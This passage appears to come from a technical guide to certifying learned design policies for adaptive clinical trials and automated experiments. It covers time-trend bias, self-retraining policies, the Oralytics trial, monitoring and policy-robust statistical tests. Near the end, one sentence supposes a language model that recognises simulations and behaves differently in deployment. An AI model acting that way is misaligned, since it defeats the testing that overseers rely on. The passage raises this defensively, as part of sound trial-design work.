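| Period one (30% respond) | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Period two (50% respond) | 12.5 of 25 | 37.5 of 75 |
| Both periods pooled | 27.5 of 75, or 36.7% | 52.5 of 125, or 42.0% |

The new treatment appears to be 5.3 percentage points better because two-thirds of the control patients came from the worse period, compared with 40% of the patients on the new treatment. The gap disappears if statisticians compare the groups within each period. It would also disappear under equal allocation, because both groups would then have a pooled rate of 40%.

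Suppose the policy always gives 75 of the second hundred patients to whichever group is ahead, and statisticians apply the usual 5% test to the pooled data. By a bell-curve approximation, they would falsely declare a difference in about 20% of trials, compared with about 5% if the response rate stayed at 40% throughout. A certifier who simulated only constant rates of 30%, 40% and 50% would not detect the problem.

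*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports published simulations of this problem. Each trial had 100 patients, randomised in groups of ten, and the response rate rose steadily by up to 24 percentage points. A rule designed to maximise the number of patients treated successfully had a false-positive rate of 5% without a trend and almost 25% with the steepest one. For a version of Thompson sampling, which favours each treatment according to the probability that it is best, the rate was about 9% even without a trend and rose to almost 15%. For a third rule, which limits treatment failures while preserving power, the rate stayed just above 5% throughout.

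The danger depends on the rule as well as the trend. Rules that protect the control group's share of patients resist trends well. In the example above, limiting the policy to a 60 to 40 split would reduce the false gap from 5.3 points to 2.0. The researchers who ran the simulations also argued that only large trends, with response rates changing by more than 25%, seriously inflate error for the patient-benefit rules. That is more reassuring for a short trial of a stable disease than for trials that run for years or take place during an epidemic, where Robertson and colleagues consider trends likely. A policy trained mainly to benefit the patients in the trial is likely to resemble the most vulnerable of these rules.

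In its draft, the FDA asks sponsors who propose response-adaptive randomisation to consider how long the trial will last and how likely routine care is to change. One remedy the FDA accepts is to change the allocation at only one or a few interim analyses and combine the stages using weights fixed in advance. This would rule out a network that revises the allocation after every patient. Other analyses are robust to trends over time and restrict the policy less, but they usually lose some power.

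Developers can also restrict where they use a policy. In *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm that weighs benefit against safety when assigning doses. They limit it to short trials in which treatment effects stay roughly constant, which they consider common in oncology and dermatology. A certifier would need to define "roughly constant" as a number, such as a rise of at most five points, and simulate trends up to that size.

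### A policy that retrains itself

A policy can change by design. *Step-DAD* begins with a network trained by deep adaptive design and retrains it during the experiment. For the problem of finding a hidden source, the procedure is:

1. The original network chooses the first τ measurements.
2. The computer works out which source positions are still plausible given the readings.
3. It simulates the remaining measurements for sources drawn from those positions, and adjusts the network's weights to gain more information from them.
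4. The adjusted network chooses the remaining measurements, or the computer repeats steps 2 and 3 later.

The justification is that the information from an experiment of T steps splits into two parts:

I(steps 1 to T) = I(steps 1 to τ) + E[ I(steps τ+1 to T, given the history so far) ]

Once the first τ results are in, only the second part can still improve. The network then needs to handle only continuations of the observed history rather than every possible history.

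Retraining the network after the sixth of ten measurements raised its information gain from about 7.0 nats to about 7.8, and retraining it after the eighth raised the gain to 7.9. Retraining helped much more when the experiment differed from the one the network had trained for. In one test, a network trained to ask people 20 questions about whether they preferred money now or more money later had to ask 40. Over the last 24 questions, the network gained at most about 1.0 nats without retraining, while a version retrained after questions 8 and 16 gained at least 4.2.

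These results make a good case for letting policies adapt, but the retrained network did not exist when the certifier ran the tests, so a certificate for the original weights covers only the first τ steps. The certifier therefore has to treat the whole updating procedure as the policy. This procedure is still a rule that takes a history and returns the next design, although part of the rule is a training run. Every simulated experiment must include that training run so that the error count includes errors caused by bad retraining.

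Simulating a policy that is retrained during each experiment takes considerable computing time. *Step-DAD* gets useful gains from about a minute of computing per experiment. At that speed, 100,000 simulated experiments would take 69 days on one processor, compared with under a minute for a fixed network that makes ten choices at 24 microseconds each. The paper estimated the information gained by most of its retrained versions from only 16 simulated histories, against 2,048 for the fixed networks. Sixteen are enough to show an average improvement, but 16 experiments without a false conclusion would be consistent with an error rate of up to 17%.

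The Tilt-Bound still applies as long as the retraining uses only data from the experiment and random numbers drawn independently of it. It would not apply if a developer looked at the results and chose better training settings by hand.

All this assumes that each experiment starts from the same original network. A laboratory might instead keep the adjusted weights for the next experiment. The policy in the fiftieth experiment would then depend on the previous 49, and the certifier would have to simulate sequences of 50 experiments to check whether the error rate grows.

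### Oralytics, a trial that kept learning

The Oralytics dental-health trial ran a continually learning algorithm outside a simulator (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). Seventy-nine people from Los Angeles dental clinics joined between September 2023 and the trial's end in July 2024. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used a phone app for 70 days. The algorithm decided whether to send an encouraging message before each person's usual morning and evening brushing, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

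The algorithm used a simple statistical model to predict whether a message would help. The inputs were the time of day, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many messages they had received and whether they had opened the app the day before. The more likely a message seemed to help, the more likely the algorithm was to send it. The team kept the probability of sending away from 0 and 1 so that later analyses could compare sending with not sending in similar situations. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its model with data from everyone in the trial.

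US rules for publicly funded trials required the team to register the intervention in advance, including the algorithm. The predictions changed weekly, so the team kept the learning procedure fixed instead and tried to avoid needing improvised changes.

The team used simulators built from earlier studies to help design that procedure, comparing one model shared by all participants with a separate model for each. They chose the shared model because it led to better brushing in every version of the simulator. After the trial, they built a new simulator from the real participants and repeated the comparison 500 times. The shared model again did better, with an average brushing score of 69.7 against 69.4. The earlier simulators had therefore led the team to the right choice, though it made little difference to brushing.

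Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) also planned for failures, which they sort by severity in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. A red problem harms participants or the scientific data, for example when the algorithm sends far too many messages or the database fails to save a value. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or personalising, for example when sensor data do not arrive. Both trigger an immediate email to the engineers, but yellow problems can wait longer because a fallback is already running. A green problem matters only if nobody records it for the later analysis. Clinic staff also checked each day how many messages participants had received.

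There were three fallbacks. Every morning the algorithm produced a 70-day schedule, so a phone that did not receive a new schedule could follow the last one. If the software could not build a schedule, it decided each message by the equivalent of a coin toss. If data were missing or garbled, the software stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

The trial needed all three. Trella and colleagues list seven faults between October 2023 and February 2024. The two largest were two-day outages of the algorithm's server. Each affected 23 or 24 participants, whose phones used their old schedules. The other five were failures to read the database or obtain app data, and each affected one to five people.

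Other faults exposed gaps in the monitoring. As more people joined, the software exceeded a limit on data requests and received empty replies, a problem that a test with a few participants would not have revealed. In another case, the algorithm was working properly, but the program that passed schedules to the phones stopped waiting too soon and sent some participants blank ones. Staff noticed on a dashboard that few participants had any messages scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault the next business day. Falling back on the old schedule presumably did not help, because a blank schedule still counts as a new one.

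As of spring 2024, the team had found no red problem caused by the algorithm. By the end, however, an engineering fault had caused data from seven participants, almost 9% of the total, to be saved incorrectly, making the data unusable. An alarm that only checks whether a value was saved cannot detect an incorrect value.

These faults were ordinary software failures, not changes in how people brush, and a simulation of the algorithm alone would not have included any of them. A developer who wants a certificate to cover the real system also has to simulate outages, empty replies and stale schedules.

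Trella and colleagues also used simulation to test whether the algorithm had really learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with messages having no effect in that situation. In the real trial, the algorithm had estimated that evening messages helped people who brushed poorly and had received few messages, and this result stood out clearly from the simulated runs. A similar estimate for mornings did not, so it was probably due to chance. Drawing conclusions directly from a learning policy's internal estimates risks this kind of false positive.

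Oralytics is a favourable case because a wrong decision means only that a participant gets one unwanted phone message or misses one. Tossing a coin is therefore an acceptable fallback, but it would be reckless for choosing between two doses of a toxic drug.

### Models that change without notice

Some policies rely on a language model that another company hosts. The company could change the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or numerical precision without changing the model's name. Because the company does not share the model file, the policy's developer cannot use a checksum to detect a change and may never learn of it.

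The developer can partly check whether the model has changed by sending it a stored set of histories every day and comparing its choices with those from the original tests. If an update alters 1% of choices at random, a set of 300 histories has a 95% chance of including at least one altered choice. If it alters 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. The check is harder when the model's choices are random, because an unchanged model will also give different answers. To detect a change from 50% to 60% in the probability of choosing one dose, the developer would need nearly 400 repeats of the same history before the change and as many after it.

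It is safer to use a model whose weights can be downloaded, or to store every choice in advance if the trial is small enough to list them all. Otherwise, the contract should guarantee one exact version of the model until after the last patient, and any refusal or missing reply should trigger the fallback design.

### Maintaining a certificate

No regulator appears to have set out how to maintain a certificate for a learned design policy, but the cases above suggest what a workable procedure might contain.

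The approval would start with a validity range, stated in quantities that staff can measure. For a drug trial, these might be a control response rate from 10% to 40%, a rise in that rate of at most five percentage points during the trial, results within three weeks and no more than 5% of results missing. The developer must have simulated the whole range, including cases where several quantities are at their limits at once.

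During the trial, statisticians would compare incoming data with the simulator's predictions. Suppose the simulator predicts that 30% of control patients will respond, and the statisticians check these patients in batches of 50. They must choose how many responses in a batch should raise an alarm. The table compares two choices, assuming that any change happens at the start of a batch.

| | Alarm at 21 or more responses | Alarm at 25 or more responses |
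|---|---|---|
| False alarms if the rate is still 30% | 1 batch in 21 | 1 batch in 420 |
| Average delay if the rate rises to 50% | 56 control patients | 90 control patients |
| Average delay if the rate rises to 40% | 114 control patients | 510 control patients |

An automated laboratory that checks many batches a day would probably need the stricter threshold, because a looser one would interrupt it constantly with false alarms. A trial with 100 control patients has only two batches, so the stricter threshold would usually miss a rise to 40%. Keeping a running total of excess responses would detect a small, lasting change sooner than checking batches separately. But in small trials, no alarm is quick enough to replace simulating the trend beforehand.

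Besides watching response rates, the statisticians could calculate how often the simulated trials produced a history like the current one. If almost none did, the network is choosing in a situation that was rare in its training, even if each result looks normal on its own. An automated laboratory should also reserve some measurements for places the policy would not choose, since measuring only where the policy chooses can hide an error in the model.

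These checks use interim results, so the independent statisticians who report to the monitoring committee should run them, not the sponsor. The developer should simulate the alarm and the fallback together with the policy. With the looser threshold, about 18% of trials with four batches would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. If every alarm switches the trial to another design, the overall error rate includes those trials.

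The fallback should be a simple design that can take over from the learned policy after any trial history. In a trial comparing two treatments, it could be equal randomisation, though this would not correct a comparison that pools patients from before and after a change. In a dose-finding trial, it could be a pause until doctors have reviewed the results, followed by a written rule that never skips a dose level.

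The last part of the procedure is a list of events that require new tests. Small changes do not justify repeating everything:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New processor or software library | Run stored histories; repeat the simulations if any choice differs |
| Response rate or trend outside the validity range | Simulate the wider range with the same policy |
| New instrument, or slower reporting of results | Check the simulator against new data, then repeat the simulations |
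| New weights, prompt, final analysis or update rule | Repeat all the simulations with new random numbers |
| More overrides by the monitoring committee than expected | Simulate the overrides and review the network's later choices |

Giving each certificate an expiry date would also be sensible, because slow changes may not trigger an alarm. Gazi and colleagues point out that society and digital health technology can change substantially within a few years. They describe the use of learning algorithms as a repeated cycle in which people deploy the algorithm, analyse the data it collects, and revise it for the next deployment. The end of each cycle is a natural time to renew the certificate.

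### Approving changes in advance

The nearest existing rule is for medical devices. Since late 2022, US law has allowed FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI-based devices in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. If FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the agreed tests and do not change the device's intended use.

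Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every year with images from more hospitals, provided the new version still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a reserved set of images. A similar plan for a design policy could specify which parts of the network the developer may retrain, how many attempts the developer may make before the tests become stricter, and the scenarios and limits for the new tests.

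The legal route does not automatically extend to the design of drug trials, because these plans cover devices. The evidence is also harder to obtain. The scan company can test each new version of its software on old images with known diagnoses, because the software does not affect what the images show. But a design policy determines which data are collected, so old trial records cannot show what would have happened if a new version had made different choices. The developer must therefore return to the simulator, and a plan that approves future networks is reliable only to the extent that the simulator remains accurate.

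Scan software and design policies also differ in when they can be updated. The scan software judges each patient separately, so the company can replace it between patients and measure each version separately. A trial reaches one conclusion from all its patients. If the developer replaces the network halfway through, neither version's certificate applies, because nobody simulated a trial that began with one and ended with the other. A change plan for a design policy should therefore allow new versions only between trials, unless the switch follows a rule that the developer has already simulated.

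## Statistical tests that stay valid under any policy

A simulated false-positive rate no longer holds once the developer retrains the network or the monitoring committee overrules it. Some statistical tests keep the false-positive rate under the limit whatever the policy does. If such a test determines the conclusion, nobody has to certify the policy for false positives, even if they understand little about how it works.

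Robertson and colleagues explain that a standard test stays approximately valid in a large adaptive trial if each treatment's share of the patients settles at a fixed proportion. For some hand-written rules, a trial of 50 to 100 patients is large enough. But a reviewer can't tell from a network's weights whether its allocation will settle, and a policy that eventually commits to one treatment violates this condition.

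### Combination tests

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the treatment does nothing. A combination test divides the trial into stages, calculates a p-value from each stage's new patients alone, and joins the p-values with a formula that the statisticians chose before the trial. The most common formula converts each p-value into a standardised result z, then takes a weighted sum:

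Z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

The example formula in *Simultaneous confidence intervals that are compatible with closed testing in adaptive designs* gives the two stages equal weights. If the first stage has a p-value of 0.10 and the second 0.02, the standardised results are 1.28 and 2.05, and Z is their sum divided by √2, or 2.36. The combined p-value is about 0.009, below the usual one-sided limit of 0.025.

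Fisher's older formula, which multiplies the two p-values, would give about 0.014 here. The statisticians have to commit to one formula in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever favours the drug.

The policy may use the first-stage results to choose the second stage's size, the share of patients on each treatment, or the kind of patient enrolled. *Adaptive enrichment trials* shows why the test stays valid, using a trial that may restrict its second stage to one subgroup. If the treatment has no effect, z₂ is an independent draw from the same bell curve whatever the policy chose, so the weighted sum also follows that curve.

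An ordinary pooled analysis lacks this protection because it weights the stages by their actual sizes. A policy could keep the second stage small after a lucky first stage and make it large after an unlucky one. The FDA warns in its draft that the false-positive rate can more than double when the interim effect determines the trial's size and the analysis doesn't account for this.

Fixed weights reduce the test's power when the trial departs from its plan. Suppose the statisticians plan two stages of 100 patients with equal weights, and the policy then enlarges the second stage to 900. Each later patient counts for much less than each early one, and the test has the power of an ordinary trial with 800 patients instead of 1,000. If the policy keeps to the planned sizes, the weighting loses no power.

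The test also assumes that each stage's p-value is valid given everything that happened before that stage. Delayed outcomes can break this assumption. In a cancer trial that measures survival, many first-stage patients are still alive at the interim analysis, and their scans may help predict how long they will live. If the policy uses the scans to decide when the trial ends, and the final analysis counts those patients' later deaths as first-stage results, the stages are no longer separate.

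Magirr, Jaki and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials* that a test with a nominal 2.5% false positive rate could then give false positives up to about 15% of the time. This worst case requires early data that predict exactly when the results will look best, which they call unrealistic. Still, a network that receives every scan might learn to exploit part of the effect. The usual remedy is to fix in advance when follow-up of the first-stage patients ends for the test, which then ignores any later deaths that doctors observe.

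If a network changes the allocation after every ten patients, each group of ten could count as a stage. Suppose the network gives all ten patients the same treatment in half of the groups. Those groups contain no comparison but keep their fixed weight. The statistician would have to enter a random draw from the standard normal distribution for each one, because entering zero would let the policy preserve a high total reached by chance by giving every later patient the same treatment. The test would then have the power of a trial with only half as many informative groups.

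*Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials* (Robertson and Wason, 2019) develops a more refined version of this approach. The method controls false positives across several treatments, even if the allocation changes after every patient, but it requires normally distributed outcomes and can substantially reduce power.

### Changing the trial after seeing the data

Statisticians can also make unplanned changes to a trial midway. They first calculate the *conditional error*, which is the probability that the original test would end in a false positive, given the results so far. They may then replace the rest of the trial with any design whose false-positive rate is no higher than the conditional error.

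Suppose the original plan was two equal stages with a 2.5% limit on false positives, and the first stage gave a p-value of 0.10. The original test would succeed only if the second-stage z-score exceeded 1.96√2 − 1.28, or 1.49, which happens 6.8% of the time when the drug does nothing. The statisticians may therefore run any new second stage they like and test it at the 6.8% level. That level would be only 0.3% after a first-stage z-score of 0, and 22% after one of 2.0. This level, called the conditional error, averages 2.5% over all possible first stages when the drug does nothing, so the trial as a whole stays within its limit.

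The replacement may have a different number of patients, more interim analyses, another allocation ratio or a different network. Brannath and Fischer (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that nobody has to state what they would have done if the interim results had been different. A monitoring committee could therefore discard the policy halfway through a trial without losing control of false positives.

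The statisticians can't change the original test after seeing the data, or relax the limit. If they drop some treatments, they must also correct for having tested several. A regulator may still reject a mathematically valid change, since FDA's draft covers only adaptations that the protocol describes beforehand.

The conditional error can be hard to calculate if the original plan relied on the network, because the rest of that plan includes all the choices the network would have made. Starting from a combination test avoids this, because its conditional error depends only on the first-stage p-value and the combination formula.

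### Replaying the policy's random choices

A re-randomization test analyses a trial by rerunning the policy that assigned the treatments. If the treatment has no effect on anyone, each patient would have had the same outcome in either arm. The statistician therefore keeps the outcomes in their original order and has the policy make new random assignments, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these reruns in which the treatment looks at least as good as it did in the real trial.

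Robertson and colleagues cite a finding that 15,000 replays are enough even for very small p-values. For a trial with 40 assignments and a network that takes 24 microseconds per choice, that is about 14 seconds of computing. The test also protects against unknown time trends, such as the improvement in routine care that distorted the pooled analysis earlier, because every replay contains the same trend. However, simulation studies have found that its power can be considerably lower than that of an unadjusted test.

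Replaying a deterministic policy with the outcomes held fixed gives no useful test. Standard deep adaptive design, for example, always begins with the same design. Given the same first outcome, the network chooses the same second design, and so on to the end. Every replay is identical to the real experiment, so the p-value is always 1.

An almost deterministic policy is little better. Suppose a network gives each of 40 patients its top-ranked treatment with 99% probability, and every patient in the real trial received that treatment. About 67% of replays would reproduce the trial exactly (0.99⁴⁰), so the p-value could not be lower than about 0.67. Capping the probability at 90% lowers this minimum to about 0.015. Developers who plan to use this test should set the cap before training.

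Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, describe simple replay as "provably powerless" on deterministic policies. They generate alternative datasets in other ways and weight each one by how likely the known policy was to produce it. These tests can detect effects even with some deterministic policies, but they need the extra assumption that each outcome depends only on the current treatment and circumstances, not on earlier treatments. They also have little power unless the statistician finds alternatives that differ from the real data and still have similar weights.

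All these tests require an exact record of the policy. *Hypothesis Testing in Sequentially Sampled Data* (2022), which extends the replay idea to data that include other variables, also requires the analyst to know how the data were sampled. A frozen network meets this condition easily, but a hosted language model that has since changed does not. A trial in which the committee overruled the network also fails the condition, because nobody can rerun the committee's decisions.

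### Evidence that accumulates by multiplication

An *e-process* is a running total of evidence that people may check at any time. It starts at 1. After each step, the statistician multiplies it by a factor E that is never negative and that, given everything so far, averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (the claim that there is no effect) is true:

M_t = E₁ × E₂ × … × E_t

Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the total ever becomes large:

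P( M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t ) ≤ α

The running total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a one-in-forty chance of ever holding 40 pounds. With a 2.5% limit on false positives, the statistician can therefore announce an effect as soon as the total reaches 40, regardless of who decides when to stop or why.

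Suppose 25% of patients recover without treatment, and the statistician bets that a new drug raises the recovery rate to 40%. Each recovery multiplies the total by 0.40/0.25, or 1.6, and each failure by 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. If the drug does nothing, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, as the method requires.

Allowing the trial to stop at any time reduces power. If the drug raises recovery to 40% and the trial can enrol at most 80 patients, the total reaches 40 in roughly 70% of trials. A conventional test run once at the end would detect the improvement in about 79%.

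These tests remain valid under a deterministic policy, provided the null hypothesis gives a distribution of outcomes for every design the policy might choose. In the source-finding problem, the null hypothesis could be that there is no source and every reading is background noise of a known size. The statistician can then calculate a valid factor for any measurement location the network selects.

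Comparing two treatments is harder when nobody knows the response rate on the old one. If the policy assigns treatments at random, the statistician can bet on the assignments instead of the responses. Suppose the policy gave a patient a 70% chance of receiving the new drug, and the patient responded. The statistician had decided beforehand to bet as if 80% of such responders had received the new drug. The stake is then multiplied by 0.8/0.7 if this patient received it and by 0.2/0.3 if not. This factor averages 1 when the drug does nothing. A patient whose treatment was assigned with certainty would add no evidence, because the factor would always be 1.

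Brannath and Fischer prove that these methods are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs above. In the trial with a first-stage p-value of 0.10, the conditional error of 6.8% corresponds to a first factor of 0.068/0.025, or about 2.7. Success in the second stage multiplies this factor by 1/0.068, giving exactly 40, while failure multiplies it by zero.

The combination test therefore makes its final decision at the second stage. This uses the whole error allowance and gives good power, but a failed trial leaves no evidence to carry forward. An e-process that ends at 12 falls short of the 40 needed to reject the null hypothesis at the 2.5% level, but the laboratory can continue later, and a new experiment that contributes a factor of 4 brings the total to 48, which is enough. However, e-processes usually leave part of the error allowance unused. Brannath and Fischer show how to recover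 some of it when the distribution of results under the null hypothesis is known.

A combination test is probably the better choice for a clinical trial with a few planned analyses. An e-process is more useful for an automated laboratory that runs continuously until its budget runs out or its manager decides to stop.

### Simulating the experiment again at the end

Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, use simulation to analyze an experiment rather than to plan it. To test whether one option has a true average of, say, 50%, they estimate everything else from the finished experiment, then simulate the experiment many times with its actual policy and a true average of 50% for that option. If the observed average is more extreme than nearly all the simulated ones, they reject 50%. Repeating the test for other values gives a confidence interval.

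Using the estimates without adjustment doesn't work, because small errors in them can distort the simulated results. Suppose an experiment tries two options equally often in its first half, then uses only the leader. When the options are equally good, a small error in the estimate for one changes how often each leads at the halfway point in the simulations. In Cho and colleagues' tests, using unadjusted estimates raised the false-positive rate by up to 12 percentage points.

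They correct it by raising the estimated averages of the other options before simulating, which they call optimism. In their version, they add 0.06 to the average of an option tried 1,000 times and 0.15 to that of one tried 100 times. The simulated policy then tries the option under test less often, so that option's average varies more and the test becomes more conservative.

The method handles some deterministic policies and can be much more precise than tests that stay valid under every policy. Cho and colleagues reanalysed a survey experiment in which an adaptive rule chose which wordings of ballot proposals to show to 1,000 people. Confidence intervals for the least popular wordings were up to about 50% narrower than those originally reported, while intervals for the most popular ones were slightly wider.

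However, the guarantee applies only as the experiment grows without limit. Cho and colleagues prove it for three kinds of policy: the half-and-half rule above, a standard rule that favours promising but uncertain options, and certain reward-seeking rules that keep some random exploration. A trained network does not necessarily belong to any of these. Until someone extends the proof, a developer who uses this method for a network has to check the test's false-positive rate by simulation.

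### Confirming first and learning afterwards

The simplest way to protect a test from a learned policy is to use only data the policy did not influence. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Klein, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) proposes a late-stage trial that begins with a phase of ordinary randomisation and tests whether the drug works using only the patients from that phase. A learned policy then chooses whom to recruit next and which treatment they get, to find out who benefits most.

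One example is warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies widely between people. Researchers tested dosing algorithms mainly in White and Asian patients, and genetic differences make the results less applicable to others. The learned stage would recruit the kinds of patients the model is most uncertain about.

The policy cannot affect a test whose data are already complete. But the patients in the learned stage add nothing to the test's power. If a trial would have 80% power with all its patients in the test, reserving half for the learned stage reduces this to about 51%. If the timing of the switch to the learned stage depends on how well the drug is doing, the statisticians will also need to correct for repeated looks.

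The test confirms only that the drug works on average, so a doctor who wants evidence for the rule for choosing patients that the learned stage produces needs another trial. Developers could also reverse the order, letting the policy learn first and then testing its recommendation in new, randomised patients. Drug development already works much like this, with exploratory trials before a confirmatory one.

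### When a Bayesian analysis can ignore the policy

A Bayesian analysis needs no correction for the policy at all, under certain conditions. For an unknown quantity θ and a history h of designs d and outcomes y, the updated belief is proportional to the prior times the probability of the history:

p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ π(d_t | h_{t−1}) × p(y_t | θ, d_t)

The policy appears only in the term π, the probability of choosing each design given the earlier history. Since π does not contain θ, it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate value of θ by the same factor and cancels. The same designs and outcomes would therefore give the same result whether the designs came from a deterministic network, a network retrained halfway through or a written rule.

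This fails if the choices depend on something missing from the history. If a nurse notices that a patient looks frail and steers them to the old treatment without recording why, the choice carries information about the outcome, and the analysis has to account for it.

It also requires the last term, the likelihood, to be correct. In the straight-line example, a Bayesian who assumed a straight line would have been almost certain of a badly wrong prediction for the middle of the range. The policy still cancels out of the formula, but a policy that measured there would have exposed the error. Robertson and colleagues make the same point about time trends, which can invalidate common Bayesian models as well as conventional tests.

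A correct Bayesian analysis doesn't limit the false-positive rate either. Suppose statisticians use a flat prior on the effect and announce a benefit when its posterior probability exceeds 97.5%. With one look, this is the same as a one-sided 2.5% test. In the two-look trial, an inert drug would pass about 4.2% of the time, even though the posterior is correct at each look. A sponsor who has to meet an error limit should therefore base the conclusion on one of the tests above.

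### What still needs simulation

None of these tests protects the participants. A policy can give half the patients a toxic dose and still produce a valid p-value. If a policy gives everyone the new drug, a valid test will rarely produce a false positive, but it will rarely detect a real effect either. Similarly, an automated laboratory could spend a month on uninformative measurements. FDA's draft adds that a trial which favours the more effective treatment may leave too few patients on one that is slightly less effective but safer.

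A valid test can also reject a badly framed null hypothesis. The source-finding e-process tests whether every reading is background noise, so a faulty sensor could push the total past 40 with no source present. A re-randomization test checks whether the drug affects anyone. If the drug helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, rejecting the null would be correct, but it would not be a reason to prescribe the drug.

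A policy can also bias estimates of how well a treatment works. Suppose a treatment works half the time, and a policy gives it to a second patient only if the first responds. The observed response rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5%. Robertson and colleagues give a general formula for this bias, which makes treatments look worse than they are when the policy gives more patients to treatments that do well early.

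The developer can therefore divide the work as follows:

| Property | How to establish it | If the simulator is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | A final test that is valid under any policy | The limit still holds |
| Power, trial size and duration | Simulation | The trial may miss a real effect or waste resources |
| Average harm | Simulation | More participants may suffer harm than predicted |
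| Maximum number of injuries | A hard limit in separate software | The limit still holds |
| Bias of the estimates | Simulation, with a correction if needed | The reported benefit may be too large or too small |
| Whether the null hypothesis asks the right question | Review by doctors or scientists | Not affected |

A test that is valid under any policy is valid whichever network runs the trial, so a developer can train 500 networks and keep the best without raising the false-positive rate. A language model that recognises simulations also can't produce a low false-positive rate in them and a high one in deployment, as long as it only chooses designs. This guarantee no longer holds if the model also decides which records to exclude or how to analyse them.

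Simulating trials of an inert drug is still worthwhile, mainly to find programming errors. If a combination test with a 2.5% limit produces false positives in 4% of 100,000 simulated trials, the cause is probably a mistake in the code or a stage that is not as separate as the statisticians thought.
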